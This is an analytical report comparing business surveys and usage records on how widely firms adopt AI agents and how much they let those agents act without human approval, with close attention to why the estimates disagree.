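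KPMG asks one question that bears on authority. The most popular way of reducing the risks of agents over the next six to twelve months, chosen by 52% of respondents, is for a person to validate the outputs without overseeing each action. The agent would act without approval, and a person would check the result afterwards. This describes what executives intend to do, not what their agents may do now. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*, most organizations would need at least several business days to stop using AI after spending on it went over budget. The question covers all AI, but a company that takes a week to stop its agents may have given them more freedom than it realizes.

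### The OECD's survey of small firms

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, does not sell AI agents. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) describes the OECD's 2026 survey of 2,018 firms in 12 countries. Almost three-quarters of the firms have fewer than ten workers. Companies such as Amazon, Rakuten and the Korean platform Kakao passed the questionnaire to businesses that use their services. Firms in Japan gave 1,376 of the responses, and firms in the United States gave 23.

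Bianchini and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent small firms in general, because the respondents are all customers of digital platforms. Among them, 61% use AI, compared with 17% of small and 30% of medium-sized firms in the OECD's official statistics for 2025. Even so, only 3.6% of the AI users named agentic AI as the most advanced kind of tool they had. That is about 45 firms, or roughly 2% of all respondents. They mostly used it to automate tasks with several steps, such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns.

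Bianchini and colleagues also give 3.6% for "AI Champions", firms that use customized or agentic AI across most of the business. The two categories overlap but are not the same, so the figure may be correct for only one of them. Three-quarters of the AI users are Japanese, and adoption among small firms elsewhere could be higher or lower.

Still, this sample probably overstates adoption among small firms, because those that sell through online platforms should be more likely than average to have an agent. Hardly any of them do, so it would be a mistake to apply McKinsey's 22% for smaller organizations to shops and self-employed tradespeople, who make up most of the world's businesses.

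| Survey | Who answered | How they were recruited | What counted as adoption | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels, 97 countries | Not described; about a third had answered in 2025 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of large organizations, 22% of smaller ones | Consulting, including on AI |
| Anthropic and Material, late 2025 | Over 500 US technical leaders | Not described | Deploying agents for workflows with several stages | 57% | AI models and a coding agent |
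| KPMG, April–May 2026 | 204 US executives, firms with $1 billion or more | Not described | Scaling, orchestrating or building agent systems | 53% | Audit, advice and an agent platform |
| OECD, late 2025 to early 2026 | 2,018 small and medium-sized firms, two-thirds of them Japanese | Through digital platforms the firms use | Agentic AI as the most advanced tool in use | 3.6% of AI users | Nothing |

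### Forecasts that pass for findings

Writers often quote forecasts beside these results as if they were results too. The best known is from Gartner (2025), a research company that sells reports and advice to technology buyers. In August 2025 it predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. The 40% is a share of software products, not of firms using agents, and it didn't come from a survey.

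The deadline for Gartner's forecast is weeks away, and it is still unclear whether the forecast has come true. Checking it would require a list of enterprise applications and a test for whether each one contains an agent, and Gartner's announcement includes neither. The announcement also gives the figure as both "40%" and "up to 40%", and any share from zero to 40% would fit the second. Surveys of firms can't settle the matter, because the forecast counts applications that contain agents, whether or not anyone uses them. An accounting package with a built-in agent counts even if every customer leaves the agent switched off, so the forecast could come true without any firm delegating decisions to an agent.

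Gartner also identified a problem it calls "agentwashing," in which people describe AI assistants, which depend on human input, as agents. Software companies have a reason to do this, so a count based on their product descriptions would be too high. The same confusion can inflate surveys, since an executive who has bought a product with "agent" in its name is likely to report having one.

Gartner has also predicted that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. CIO Dive quotes Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst who also presented the forecast about applications, as saying that most such projects were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". Both forecasts could prove correct, since software companies could build agents into many products while their customers abandon many of their own projects.

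In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. This is a good reason to discount the other plans reported in surveys like these, such as the intention of 81% of Anthropic's respondents to take on more complex uses of agents in 2026.

### Why these surveys are still worth using

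Despite their faults, consultancy and vendor surveys are useful because they cover agents. The American, British and Canadian statistical agencies use better samples and describe their methods more fully, but they publish no figures on agents.

These surveys also reach the companies that matter most for estimating harm. A bank with 100,000 employees might run more agents than all the small firms in a city, yet a survey that counts each firm once gives the bank the same weight as a bakery. McKinsey's 595 respondents and KPMG's 204 all describe large organizations, which in McKinsey's data are almost twice as likely as smaller ones to be scaling agents. A survey of large companies is therefore a sensible place to start when estimating how much agents do, as opposed to how many firms have one.

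Consultancy surveys also have the advantage of speed. KPMG published its spring results on 24 June 2026, 30 days after it stopped collecting answers, and McKinsey took 11 weeks. The Census Bureau's fortnightly figure is quicker still, but it covers only AI use.

The sponsors have also published results that run against their commercial interests. McKinsey, which sells AI projects to companies of all sizes, reported no growth in agent use at the smaller ones. It also reported that 37% of organizations credited AI with any effect on profits, about the same share as a year earlier. KPMG published its 26% figure even though it disputed it.

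The best reason to take the figures for large companies seriously is that two of the surveys produced roughly similar results. KPMG and McKinsey both surveyed organizations with revenues of about $1 billion or more in May 2026. KPMG found that 47% were scaling or orchestrating agents, not counting the 6% still building systems, while McKinsey found 40%. KPMG's sample is entirely American and McKinsey's is worldwide, which may explain the gap. Both figures could be too high if executives at companies with agents were more likely to respond. Unless that effect is strong, about two-fifths of the largest companies were running agents beyond the pilot stage by mid-2026.

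## Why the two kinds of survey disagree

Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* lists estimates from 9% to 78% for the share of American businesses using AI in 2025. Many more organizations have measured AI use than agent use, so it is possible to compare their methods and roughly estimate how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. The same causes affect surveys of agents.

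### The wording of the question

In November 2025, the Census Bureau widened its survey question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%.

Little of that rise can be real growth. The U.S. Census Bureau has no data for the six weeks from 6 October to 16 November because of the federal government shutdown, and some firms will have started using AI in that time. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, finds that the old measure rose by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, six weeks would add about half a point. The Bureau drew both readings from the same yearly sample and weighted them the same way, so the new wording probably accounts for more than six of the seven points.

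The jump also varied by industry, as one would expect. Allen found that measured use rose by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI could already answer yes to the old question because it was using AI to produce its service, while a factory that used AI only for marketing or bookkeeping had to answer no.

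Treating the two series as one exaggerates how fast AI has spread. With the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from about 4% in late 2023 to 10% in September 2025. With the new wording, it rose from 17% in November 2025 to 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Multiplying the growth within each series gives about a threefold increase over two and a half years, while comparing the first figure with the last gives a fivefold one.

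Neither wording is a mistake. The Bureau meant the old one to capture significant uses of AI, not simple tasks like drafting emails. But it would have missed some systems with real authority. A wholesaler could have used an agent every day to chase unpaid invoices and truthfully answered no, because that work is accounting.

### One question or a list of technologies

The American figures still differed from Europe's after the wording changed. The survey Eurostat coordinates lists eight technologies, from machine learning and speech recognition to software that generates text, and counts a firm as a user if it uses any of them for any business purpose. The Census Bureau asks a single general question with a few examples.

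The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) projects what the American figure would be on the European measure, using European firms' reports of what they use AI for. About 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organizing business processes. The share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production, and countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other.

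In early 2025, about 7% of American firms said they used AI in producing goods or services, a higher share than in any European country except Austria and Sweden. If the relationship between this measure and the share of firms using AI for any purpose is the same in the US as in Europe, about 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands.

The Census Bureau's first reading with the new wording was 17%, half the projection. The gap is wider with newer data, because the production measure had reached 10% by October 2025, and the same method then projects 45.4%.

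Firm size explains little of the difference. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the St. Louis Fed finds that dropping those firms from the American data has no major effect. Its economists suspect that listing specific technologies leads more firms to report using AI. A manager who says no to a general question about AI may recognize a transcription tool when "speech recognition" appears on a form. They also note that the Census Bureau's two AI supplements, which asked about more technologies and more business functions, found higher rates than the general question.

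The list probably explains some of the 28-point difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even when the latest supplement asked about employees' use of AI and gave examples such as coding and writing emails, only 23% of firms said yes, five points more than for the general question.

Part of the gap may come from the projection itself. A European manager whose firm uses AI only in marketing can tick marketing and leave production blank. An American manager in the same position had only one yes-or-no question, and may have answered yes to avoid denying that the firm used AI. If so, the old American figure already included firms that Europeans would have listed under other purposes, and scaling it up exaggerates the total. A rate of 45.4% would also put the US ahead of Denmark, which had the highest rate in the EU in 2025.

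### Counting firms or counting employees

A survey can count each firm equally or in proportion to its staff. If a town has nine shops of ten people each and a factory that employs 910, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 91% of its workers are employed by a firm that does.

American employment is also concentrated in large firms, though less extremely. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56.2% of workers, while firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% and employ 26.6%. Since large firms use AI more, weighting firms by employment raises the measured rate substantially. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the same survey responses give an AI use rate of 18% when each firm counts once and 32% when firms count in proportion to their employees.

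Economists often cite weighting to explain why surveys of executives find much higher AI use. The main example is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 78% of US firms use AI. The paper weights US answers by employment, so the figure means that firms using AI employ about 78% of workers. Allen thinks that differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the biggest cause of the gap between this result and the Census figure. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the gap to weighting.

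Judging by the published numbers, weighting probably explains the smaller part of the gap. The Census Bureau's 18% and the executives' 78% are 60 points apart, and weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of them. Removing the weights from the executives' answers lowers their figure only to 69.4%. That unweighted sample still has too many large firms to represent the economy, since 27.4% of its firms have 250 or more employees. But the Census Bureau found AI use at only 37% of firms that size in the spring of 2026, so even a sample made up entirely of large firms should fall well short of 69%.

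### Who answers

Yotzov and colleagues believe that senior executives know best what their firms do. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The American answers came from 1,032 members of the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly panel run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The executives saw a list of seven items: text generation using large language models, visual content creation, data processing and image processing using machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other".

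The list of what counts as AI is broad, so a factory with a robot arm and no other AI could count as a user. But even if only text generation with language models is counted, the American figure is 54%, far above the 32% for all kinds of AI in the Census Bureau's survey.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues criticized the other two kinds of survey in a footnote. They said that Census Bureau respondents are typically not executives and may not be informed about AI use. They also called McKinsey's survey a paid internet survey and said it was unclear whether its respondents were executives. The introduction to the March revision omits the footnote.

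Goldschlag, who co-wrote an earlier study of the Census survey, disputes the first criticism. The Census researchers compared answers from different kinds of respondents, from owners and top executives to administrative staff, and their results suggest that job title could explain only a modest difference. In small firms, the respondent is also more likely to be the boss. If respondents' ignorance were the main problem, the Census figures for small firms should be the most accurate, and those were about 18% in early 2026. The Bureau also tests new questions in interviews with likely respondents, and it rewrites or drops any that they can't answer.

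Allen puts "do not know" answers at 10% to 11% of responses in late 2025. Even if every one of those businesses used AI, the Census figure would have been about 29%. Any further undercount would have to come from businesses that wrongly answered no.

Britain provides the best comparison, because two surveys there offer nearly the same list of technologies to businesses with ten or more employees. The ONS found that 35% used at least one in June 2026. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, the British part of the study by Yotzov and colleagues, had found 71% about six months earlier. The form of the question cannot explain the 36-point gap. The panel weights its figure by employment, which gives large firms more influence, but the ONS found a rate of only 49% even at firms with 250 or more employees. Unless the very largest companies are far more likely to use AI than the rest of that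 group, at least 20 points must come from who answers for each firm and which firms take part.

That doesn't show which survey is wrong. Executives may know about AI projects that an accounts clerk has never heard of, but they may also overstate their firms' use of AI. Allen suggests that senior leaders now face pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas soon after generative AI became popular, security worries may have led firms to under-report it. No one has measured how strong this effect is. Technology heads may both know more and have more reason to exaggerate, which could partly explain why KPMG's survey of them found far more use of agents than its survey of American business leaders.

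Allen uses a survey of workers, the Real-Time Population Survey. In November 2025, 41% of American workers in that survey said they used generative AI for their jobs, although only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the same percentage for a different measure, the share of employment at firms where employees use AI in their work. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses AI and hardly anyone elsewhere does.

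That is very unlikely. In Britain, for example, the ONS found that only 15% of businesses with ten or more employees said that over half of their staff used AI in their daily work. Part of the mismatch arises because the worker survey includes people the Census survey leaves out, such as government employees. The rest suggests that whoever fills in the Census form doesn't know about all of their colleagues' AI use. Allen doubts that AI use hidden from managers still explains much of the disagreement, because executives report such high rates. But someone other than an executive may be filling in the Census form.

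### Who never answers

Only about one in ten businesses replies to the Census Bureau's official survey, and about one in four to the ONS's. If firms that use AI are less likely to reply than similar firms that don't, the published figures are too low.

For nonresponse to make a true rate of 34%, the St. Louis Fed's first projection, appear as 18%, firms using AI would have to be a little over two-fifths as likely to reply as other firms. For the later projection of 45.4%, they would have to be about a quarter as likely. The Bureau already adjusts for state, industry and broad size class, so this difference in response rates would have to exist among fairly similar firms. Some difference is plausible, but a fourfold one seems too large.

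Private sources have the opposite problem, and it can be serious. According to Goldschlag, 48% of the businesses tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company, were paying for AI by February 2026, when the Census figure was 18%. Ramp's figure comes from payment records, so it doesn't depend on how a question is worded or what a respondent knows, and it leaves out firms that use only free tools. A few points of the 30-point gap may come from purchases that managers don't know about, but most of it probably reflects the kind of business that becomes a Ramp customer.

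A survey advertised as being about AI may attract businesses that are already excited about it. The executive panels have some protection against this. The American and British panels date from 2014 and 2016 and regularly ask about sales, employment and other ordinary business matters, so few members will have joined because of AI. Yotzov and colleagues explain that staff recruit these members by telephone, confirm their identity and don't pay them. Paid online surveys of executives are riskier. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which as many as 80% of the participants in such surveys were impostors.

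The panels could still attract better-run firms, which tend to use more AI. To show that their panels are representative, Yotzov and colleagues plot ten years of members' sales and employment growth against national statistics, and the lines match closely. But they first adjusted the survey data to have the same average and variance as the official series, so the charts show only that the panels' good and bad years coincide with the economy's. They can't show whether panel members grow faster than other firms, and they don't test the answers about AI.

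### A worked example

McKinsey's figure for smaller organizations has several of these problems. In its 2026 survey, 22% of respondents from organizations with less than $1 billion in revenue said their organizations were scaling AI agents. Only about 18% of American firms were using any AI at the start of that year. Every firm that scales agents uses AI, so the two figures can't both be accurate for the same population.

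Neither McKinsey's choice of whom to ask nor the timing of the surveys explains the disagreement. McKinsey asked the question only of people whose organizations regularly use AI, but Tinkoff and colleagues calculated the 22% as a share of the full sample, including organizations that don't use AI. The Census figure had reached only 19.8% by the time McKinsey began its survey in May.

Firm size is a more plausible explanation. Some of McKinsey's "smaller" organizations may employ thousands of people, while about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The ONS found that in Britain, 28% of businesses with up to nine employees use AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. If a sample contained only these two kinds of firm, the expected share using AI would be 28% plus 21 percentage points times the proportion of large firms. The last column below shows what share of those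 AI users would have to be scaling agents to produce McKinsey's 22%.

| Large firms in the sample | Expected share using any AI | Share of AI users scaling agents, to reach 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, about the same as in the US economy | 28% | 78% |
| 25% | 33% | 66% |
| 50% | 39% | 57% |
| 100% | 49% | 45% |

A sample with more large firms could produce the 22% figure, but this is not very plausible. Even if all of McKinsey's "smaller" organizations had at least 250 employees, almost half of those using AI would have to be scaling agents to reach that figure. Among British firms of that size that use AI, only 9% told the ONS they used it extensively.

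McKinsey's figure for all agent use is harder to reconcile. Another 37% of respondents from smaller organizations said their organizations were experimenting with or piloting agents, which brings the total to 59%. That is higher than the 49% of large British firms that use any AI, so no mix of firm sizes can produce it. Firm size would explain about 10 of the 31 points between 28% and 59% if half the sample were large firms, leaving 20, and 21 points if every firm were large, leaving 10. The unexplained gap is larger than that in both cases, because some firms that use AI have no agents.

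British rates are also a generous basis for comparison. With the American rate for firms with 250 or more employees, which is 37%, a gap of at least 22 points would remain. McKinsey's respondents come from 97 countries, and no official survey covers them all, so the right rate for comparison could be somewhat higher or lower.

Loose use of the word "agent" can't explain the remaining gap. A manager who calls a chatbot an agent inflates the count of agents, but the firm does use AI, so it belongs in the official figure too. The exception would be ordinary automation software with no AI that people call an agent. Otherwise, the gap must arise because organizations that answer McKinsey are keener on AI than others of their size, and because some people who answer official surveys overlook AI that their firms use. The British comparison suggests that these two causes together can account for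 20 points or more, but nobody has separated their effects.

### Which figure answers which question

A legislator who wants to know how many American businesses a rule on AI would affect should use the share calculated by counting each firm once. Allen calls the Census survey the best source for this, but it is the wrong source for estimating how many people work at firms that use AI.

The two estimates, 32% from the Census Bureau and 78% from the survey of executives, are too far apart to average with any confidence. Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools. The Census Bureau's figure is probably too low, given how many workers say they use AI. Surveys of workers are the best source for how many people use AI in their jobs, but they don't show what employers have set up to run without those workers.

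No figure for agents is equivalent to the Census figure. McKinsey's survey helps show whether organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue are extending agents beyond pilots, but its 22% figure for smaller organizations describes only those that responded.

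## What firms say about AI acting without human checks

Few researchers have asked firms about oversight. Some asked whether a person checks what the AI produces, and others asked whether a tool makes decisions alone, how far an agent gets before someone steps in, or how much autonomy it has. Nearly all found that firms rarely let AI run with no human involvement. But a firm can keep a person involved and still let an agent act before that person has approved anything, and this looks common in the one survey detailed enough to show it.

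### Who checks the output

The fullest evidence on human checks on AI comes from *AI Adoption Research*, published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Between 12 February and 2 May 2025, the department's contractors interviewed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone, asking each time for the person responsible for technology. In trial interviews, some people thought the survey was irrelevant to them once the introduction mentioned AI, so the interviewers opened with advances in technology instead, which should have made it harder for AI enthusiasts to dominate the sample. Only 9% of the businesses on the call list gave an interview, but most of the others never answered or never reached a decision, and 2,732 refused.

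Of these firms, 16% used AI. Among the users, 67% reported significant human input or checking of what the AI produced, 17% reported some, 10% a little and 2% none. The rest said it varied or they did not know. The 2% that reported none make up about 0.3% of British firms.

DSIT also held 100 longer interviews, which suggest that answering "none" in the survey, as 2% of firms did, is a sign of trivial AI use more than of delegated authority. The firms that did no checking tended to be those that had only just started with AI or seldom used it. Most were using ChatGPT for jobs they thought too minor to check. One small construction firm didn't monitor its AI because it used the tools about once a month, for very basic tasks.

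The 67% is also hard to interpret. Of the firms using AI, 85% used it to generate or process text, and someone who reads an AI-written blog post before publishing it has both checked the output and approved the action. With an agent, a person may check an action only after the agent has taken it. Suppose one firm's agent drafts payments that a clerk releases, while another firm's agent makes the payments and a clerk reviews them on Friday. Managers at both firms could truthfully report significant checking, but only the second firm has delegated the authority to pay. The published results don't show which arrangement respondents had in mind, because the question printed beneath them in DSIT's report is an unrelated one about staff numbers.

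### Agents in the same survey

The AI Adoption Research also found that 7% of firms using AI in spring 2025 used what DSIT calls agentic AI, including firms still piloting it. Since 16% of firms with five or more employees used AI, this works out to about 1.1% of all firms of that size.

Even this small figure probably includes many systems that are not AI agents. DSIT's glossary gives autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation as examples of agentic AI. Robotic process automation is software that repeats a set sequence of clicks and entries, and it often contains no AI. Of the 59 agentic AI users in the sample, 13% had used it for more than two years, which means they started before spring 2023, when hardly any firm could have had an agent built on a language model. Among firms that used AI or planned to, agentic AI was at least as common in the group covering agriculture, mining,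 manufacturing and energy (12%) as in information and communication (10%), where coding agents would be expected. Few people in the longer interviews had heard the term, and very few could explain it.

The 1% could also be too low, because DSIT's definition of text generation includes writing computer code, and a software firm with a coding agent could easily have reported it only under that heading. The figure is best read as a sign that agents of any sort were rare among ordinary British firms in early 2025.

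### Decisions without human involvement

For DSIT's newer *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, Ipsos surveyed 4,450 businesses by telephone or online between October 2025 and January 2026. Unlike the AI Adoption Research, the survey included sole traders. Of the businesses using AI, 5% said they used "tools or systems that make decisions automatically without human involvement".

Ipsos put this question only to businesses that handled digitised data and used AI, so finding the share of all businesses takes three steps:

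| | All businesses | Sole traders | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle digitised data | 86% | 83% | 96% |
| Of those, use AI | 41% | 40% | 82% |
| Of those, use automated decision-making | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Implied share of the whole group | 1.8% | 1.7% | 6.3% |

Large businesses were more than three times as likely as the average business to let an AI tool make decisions on its own, mostly because they are more than twice as likely to use AI at all. Among businesses that use AI, size makes less difference.

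Automated decisions and agents overlap only partly, so the 1.8% is not a count of firms with agents. The shop's refund bot is an agent that makes automated decisions. The lender's fixed rule also makes automated decisions but is not an agent, and the lender would be counted only if its staff used AI for something else, such as writing letters. The owner of the overnight coding agent might well answer no to Ipsos. The published figures don't show how many of the yes answers were due to agents.

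In the same survey, only 21% of AI-using businesses, or about 7% of all businesses, said their AI tools were integrated into existing business systems, such as customer records or accounting software. An agent needs some such connection before it can change a customer's record or pay a bill, so the AI at most of the other AI-using businesses had little to act on. This figure may work better as a rough upper limit on agent use, though it could miss some agents, since a respondent might not consider a programmer's coding agent integrated with anything.

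Comparing editions of the survey doesn't reliably show whether automated decision-making is growing, because DSIT changed both the wording of the question and the set of businesses that received it, and it warns that this affects the comparison. For 2023–24, about 1% of businesses handling digitised data, and 10% of large ones, reported using data for automated decision-making. In the newer survey, the shares were about 2% and 6.6%. Taken at face value, the share doubled overall but fell by a third among large businesses.

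### How far large organizations let agents go

Most businesses in each DSIT survey had no agents. Gartner (2025) instead surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025. They worked in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and each of their organizations had 250 or more full-time staff. Three-quarters had deployed some form of AI agent or were piloting or deploying one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defines as goal-driven tools that need no human oversight.

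The 15% includes organizations that were only considering fully autonomous agents, so the share running one must have been lower, though Gartner gives no separate figure. Three-quarters of organizations had agents, so even if all of the 15% were among them, four in five organizations with agents were not considering fully autonomous ones.

Gartner's definition of full autonomy excludes agents whose work a supervisor has to review afterwards, even if nobody approves their actions in advance. The 15% therefore covers only the far end of the range, close to level 5, the observer level, in the Knight Institute scheme. The other 85% may include firms that delegate a good deal to agents without approving their actions in advance.

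The IT leaders' reasons were mostly about trust. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their supplier's ability to protect them from hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance structures for agents, and 74% thought agents gave attackers a new way in. More reliable models could remove the worry about hallucinations fairly quickly, but they would do less about governance or security. Gartner sells advice on governing agents, so it has some interest in finding that companies feel unready, whereas companies that sell agents have the opposite interest.

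*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 306 practitioners who build AI agents and 20 interview-based case studies, all conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately limited their agents, giving up some capability to keep control, because making agents behave reliably was their hardest problem. They recruited participants through a Berkeley conference on agents, a meetup for people running them, an online course and social media, and they describe the study as documenting the leading edge. Even in this group, about two-thirds (68%) were not letting agents run for hundreds of steps in 2025. The exact share is uncertain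 because every question was optional and some drew only 53 answers. With that few answers, a true share anywhere from about 55% to 80% could produce a result of 68%.

Limiting an agent's steps doesn't limit its authority, though. In ten steps an agent could find a customer, open the account, change the bank details and send a confirmation, while another might read 300 web pages without a pause and leave nothing to undo. "Intervention" can also mean either a manager approving an action or a user reading the finished answer.

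Pan and colleagues report that 93% of the agents serve human users, which they say enables direct oversight. This is reasonable for the 52% of users who are employees, such as a salesperson who reads the agent's suggestion before acting on it. But 40% are customers, who may complain about a wrong answer but can't see the agent's other answers or stop it from repeating the mistake. Fifteen of the 20 systems in the case studies could also work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches, so a person may not see any results until a whole night's requests have been processed.

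### Agents in finance, graded by autonomy

Financial regulators have asked the most useful question, because they had firms grade their agents. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers and markets, have run four surveys of AI in the industry. The latest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one grade:

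| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Do they act without prior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | No |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | Probably, inside the rules |
| Act with conditional autonomy, where certain actions need a person's approval | 22% | Yes, for all other actions |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Yes |

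Press coverage led with the 2% of firms, about two of them, that have broadly autonomous agents. The middle rows show that many more firms let an agent take at least some actions without approval. On the strictest reading, which excludes agents that follow predefined rules, the share is at least 22%. If those agents also act without asking, as the wording suggests, it is at least 46%, and it could be as high as 70% if no firm appears in more than one of the last three rows.

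A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Together, these figures imply that 58% of financial firms gave agents autonomy, which is far above the regulators' 2% but within the range of 46% to 70%. If the Alliance counted any degree of autonomy, the two surveys may be broadly consistent and differ only in how much freedom an agent needs to count as autonomous.

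The regulators also found that firms most often used agents for office productivity and coding. Agents handled automated communications with customers at 16% of firms, a share that would rise to 34% if planned deployments went ahead. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, even including plans for the coming year, and the same limit held for starting payments and for approving outcomes for customers. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades. Like ExxonMobil with its wells, these firms seem to hold back authority where a mistake would do the most harm.

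The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also has a figure of 2%, but that is a share of AI uses, not of firms, so the two figures can't show whether anything changed in two years. Across the 118 firms that responded in 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24%, or about 13% of all uses, were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Another 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

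If 100 firms have ten AI uses each, 2% of those uses is 20 systems, which could belong to anywhere from two to 20 firms. The 2024 figures also cover every kind of AI, and only 17% of uses were foundation models, the large general-purpose models that today's agents run on. A conventional fraud model that blocks card payments on its own would count as fully autonomous, even though it is not an agent.

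The 2026 sample is small, and *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a notice about the survey from the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the survey as voluntary. The firms may also have understated their agents' freedom, because a bank answering its own regulator has reason to look careful, whereas an executive answering KPMG may want to look advanced. Finance is unusually closely supervised, so a software company would probably report more autonomy.

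### What the respondent can't see

All of these results depend on one person, or a small group, knowing what an organization's AI does. DSIT acknowledges that because it interviewed whoever oversees technology, it learned nothing about "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the firm's knowledge. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found that only 17% of businesses using AI had a policy on it, and 5% had one in writing. Of those with a policy, 62% said it covered the AI's access to the firm's data and files, so only about one in ten AI-using businesses had any rule about what the AI may access. In the rest, the employee who installs an agent decides how much authority it gets, and the manager who answers the survey may never hear about it.

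Large businesses are better organized, and 56% of those using AI had a written policy, but they also have more uses of AI to keep track of. When DSIT asked how much checking firms did, only 1% of answers were "it varies", although any firm that uses AI for both advertising copy and accounts presumably checks one more closely than the other. Respondents seem to have described their typical use. If a firm honestly answered "significant checking", the survey would miss an agent with unusual freedom in one department.

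Financial firms have the most elaborate controls. In the regulators' survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. According to 凤凰网, just 24% said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. So even in this sector, some of the firms that reported agents acting "within predefined rules" may be repeating what a supplier told them about the product.

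The checks may also be weak. Most firms in DSIT's longer interviews regarded human review as critically important, but they usually left it to whoever had been using the tool, and only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. That may be enough for a blog post that the writer can read in two minutes, but it is much less reassuring when an agent has changed 40 files and a proper review could take longer than the employee expected to spend on the whole task. DSIT's categories, which run from "significant" to "none", don't measure how long a check takes or how often it leads anyone to reject the work, so a careful audit and a quick glance can fall into the same category.

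### How old the answers are

Most of the evidence is also out of date for a technology that changes this quickly. DSIT finished its interviews on checking in May 2025, and Gartner finished its survey that June. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, then the best available. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* ended in January, and only the regulators' latest survey describes 2026 itself.

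The older figures are probably too low by now. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they limited their agents because the agents were unreliable, and owners have less reason to interrupt an agent after ten steps if it makes fewer mistakes. In early 2025, only 24% of 50 British firms planning to adopt agentic AI expected to do so within a year, which suggested slow growth. But most people DSIT interviewed had barely heard of agentic AI, so those plans are a poor guide to what the firms did once their software suppliers began adding agents to products they already had.

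The regulators' 2% figure is the best evidence against a sudden jump in full autonomy, because 80% of the firms surveyed had agents in 2026. But it covers only one cautious industry, and nobody has asked retailers, software companies or manufacturers the same graded question.

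## What usage records show about agent autonomy

AI companies keep logs of what their customers' agents did. Unlike surveys, these logs include programmers who use coding agents without telling anyone, and they aren't distorted by managers who call a chatbot an agent. But they count actions and sessions rather than firms, and they don't record what happens inside the customer's own systems. The most detailed studies come from Anthropic, so the evidence is mostly about its Claude models.

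### What a provider can see

Suppose the shop runs its refund bot on Claude. The shop's software sends each complaint to Anthropic through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's programs use another's. Along with the complaint, it sends the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools, including one for looking up orders and one for paying refunds. Claude responds with a tool call, such as a request to refund $30 on a particular order, which the shop's software then handles.

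Anthropic can analyse the complaint, the instructions and the tool call, but it can't tell whether the shop's software pays the $30 at once, holds the payment until an employee clicks a button, or is part of a test system with invented customers. Anthropic's records look much the same in all three cases, but the bot has the authority to pay only in the first.

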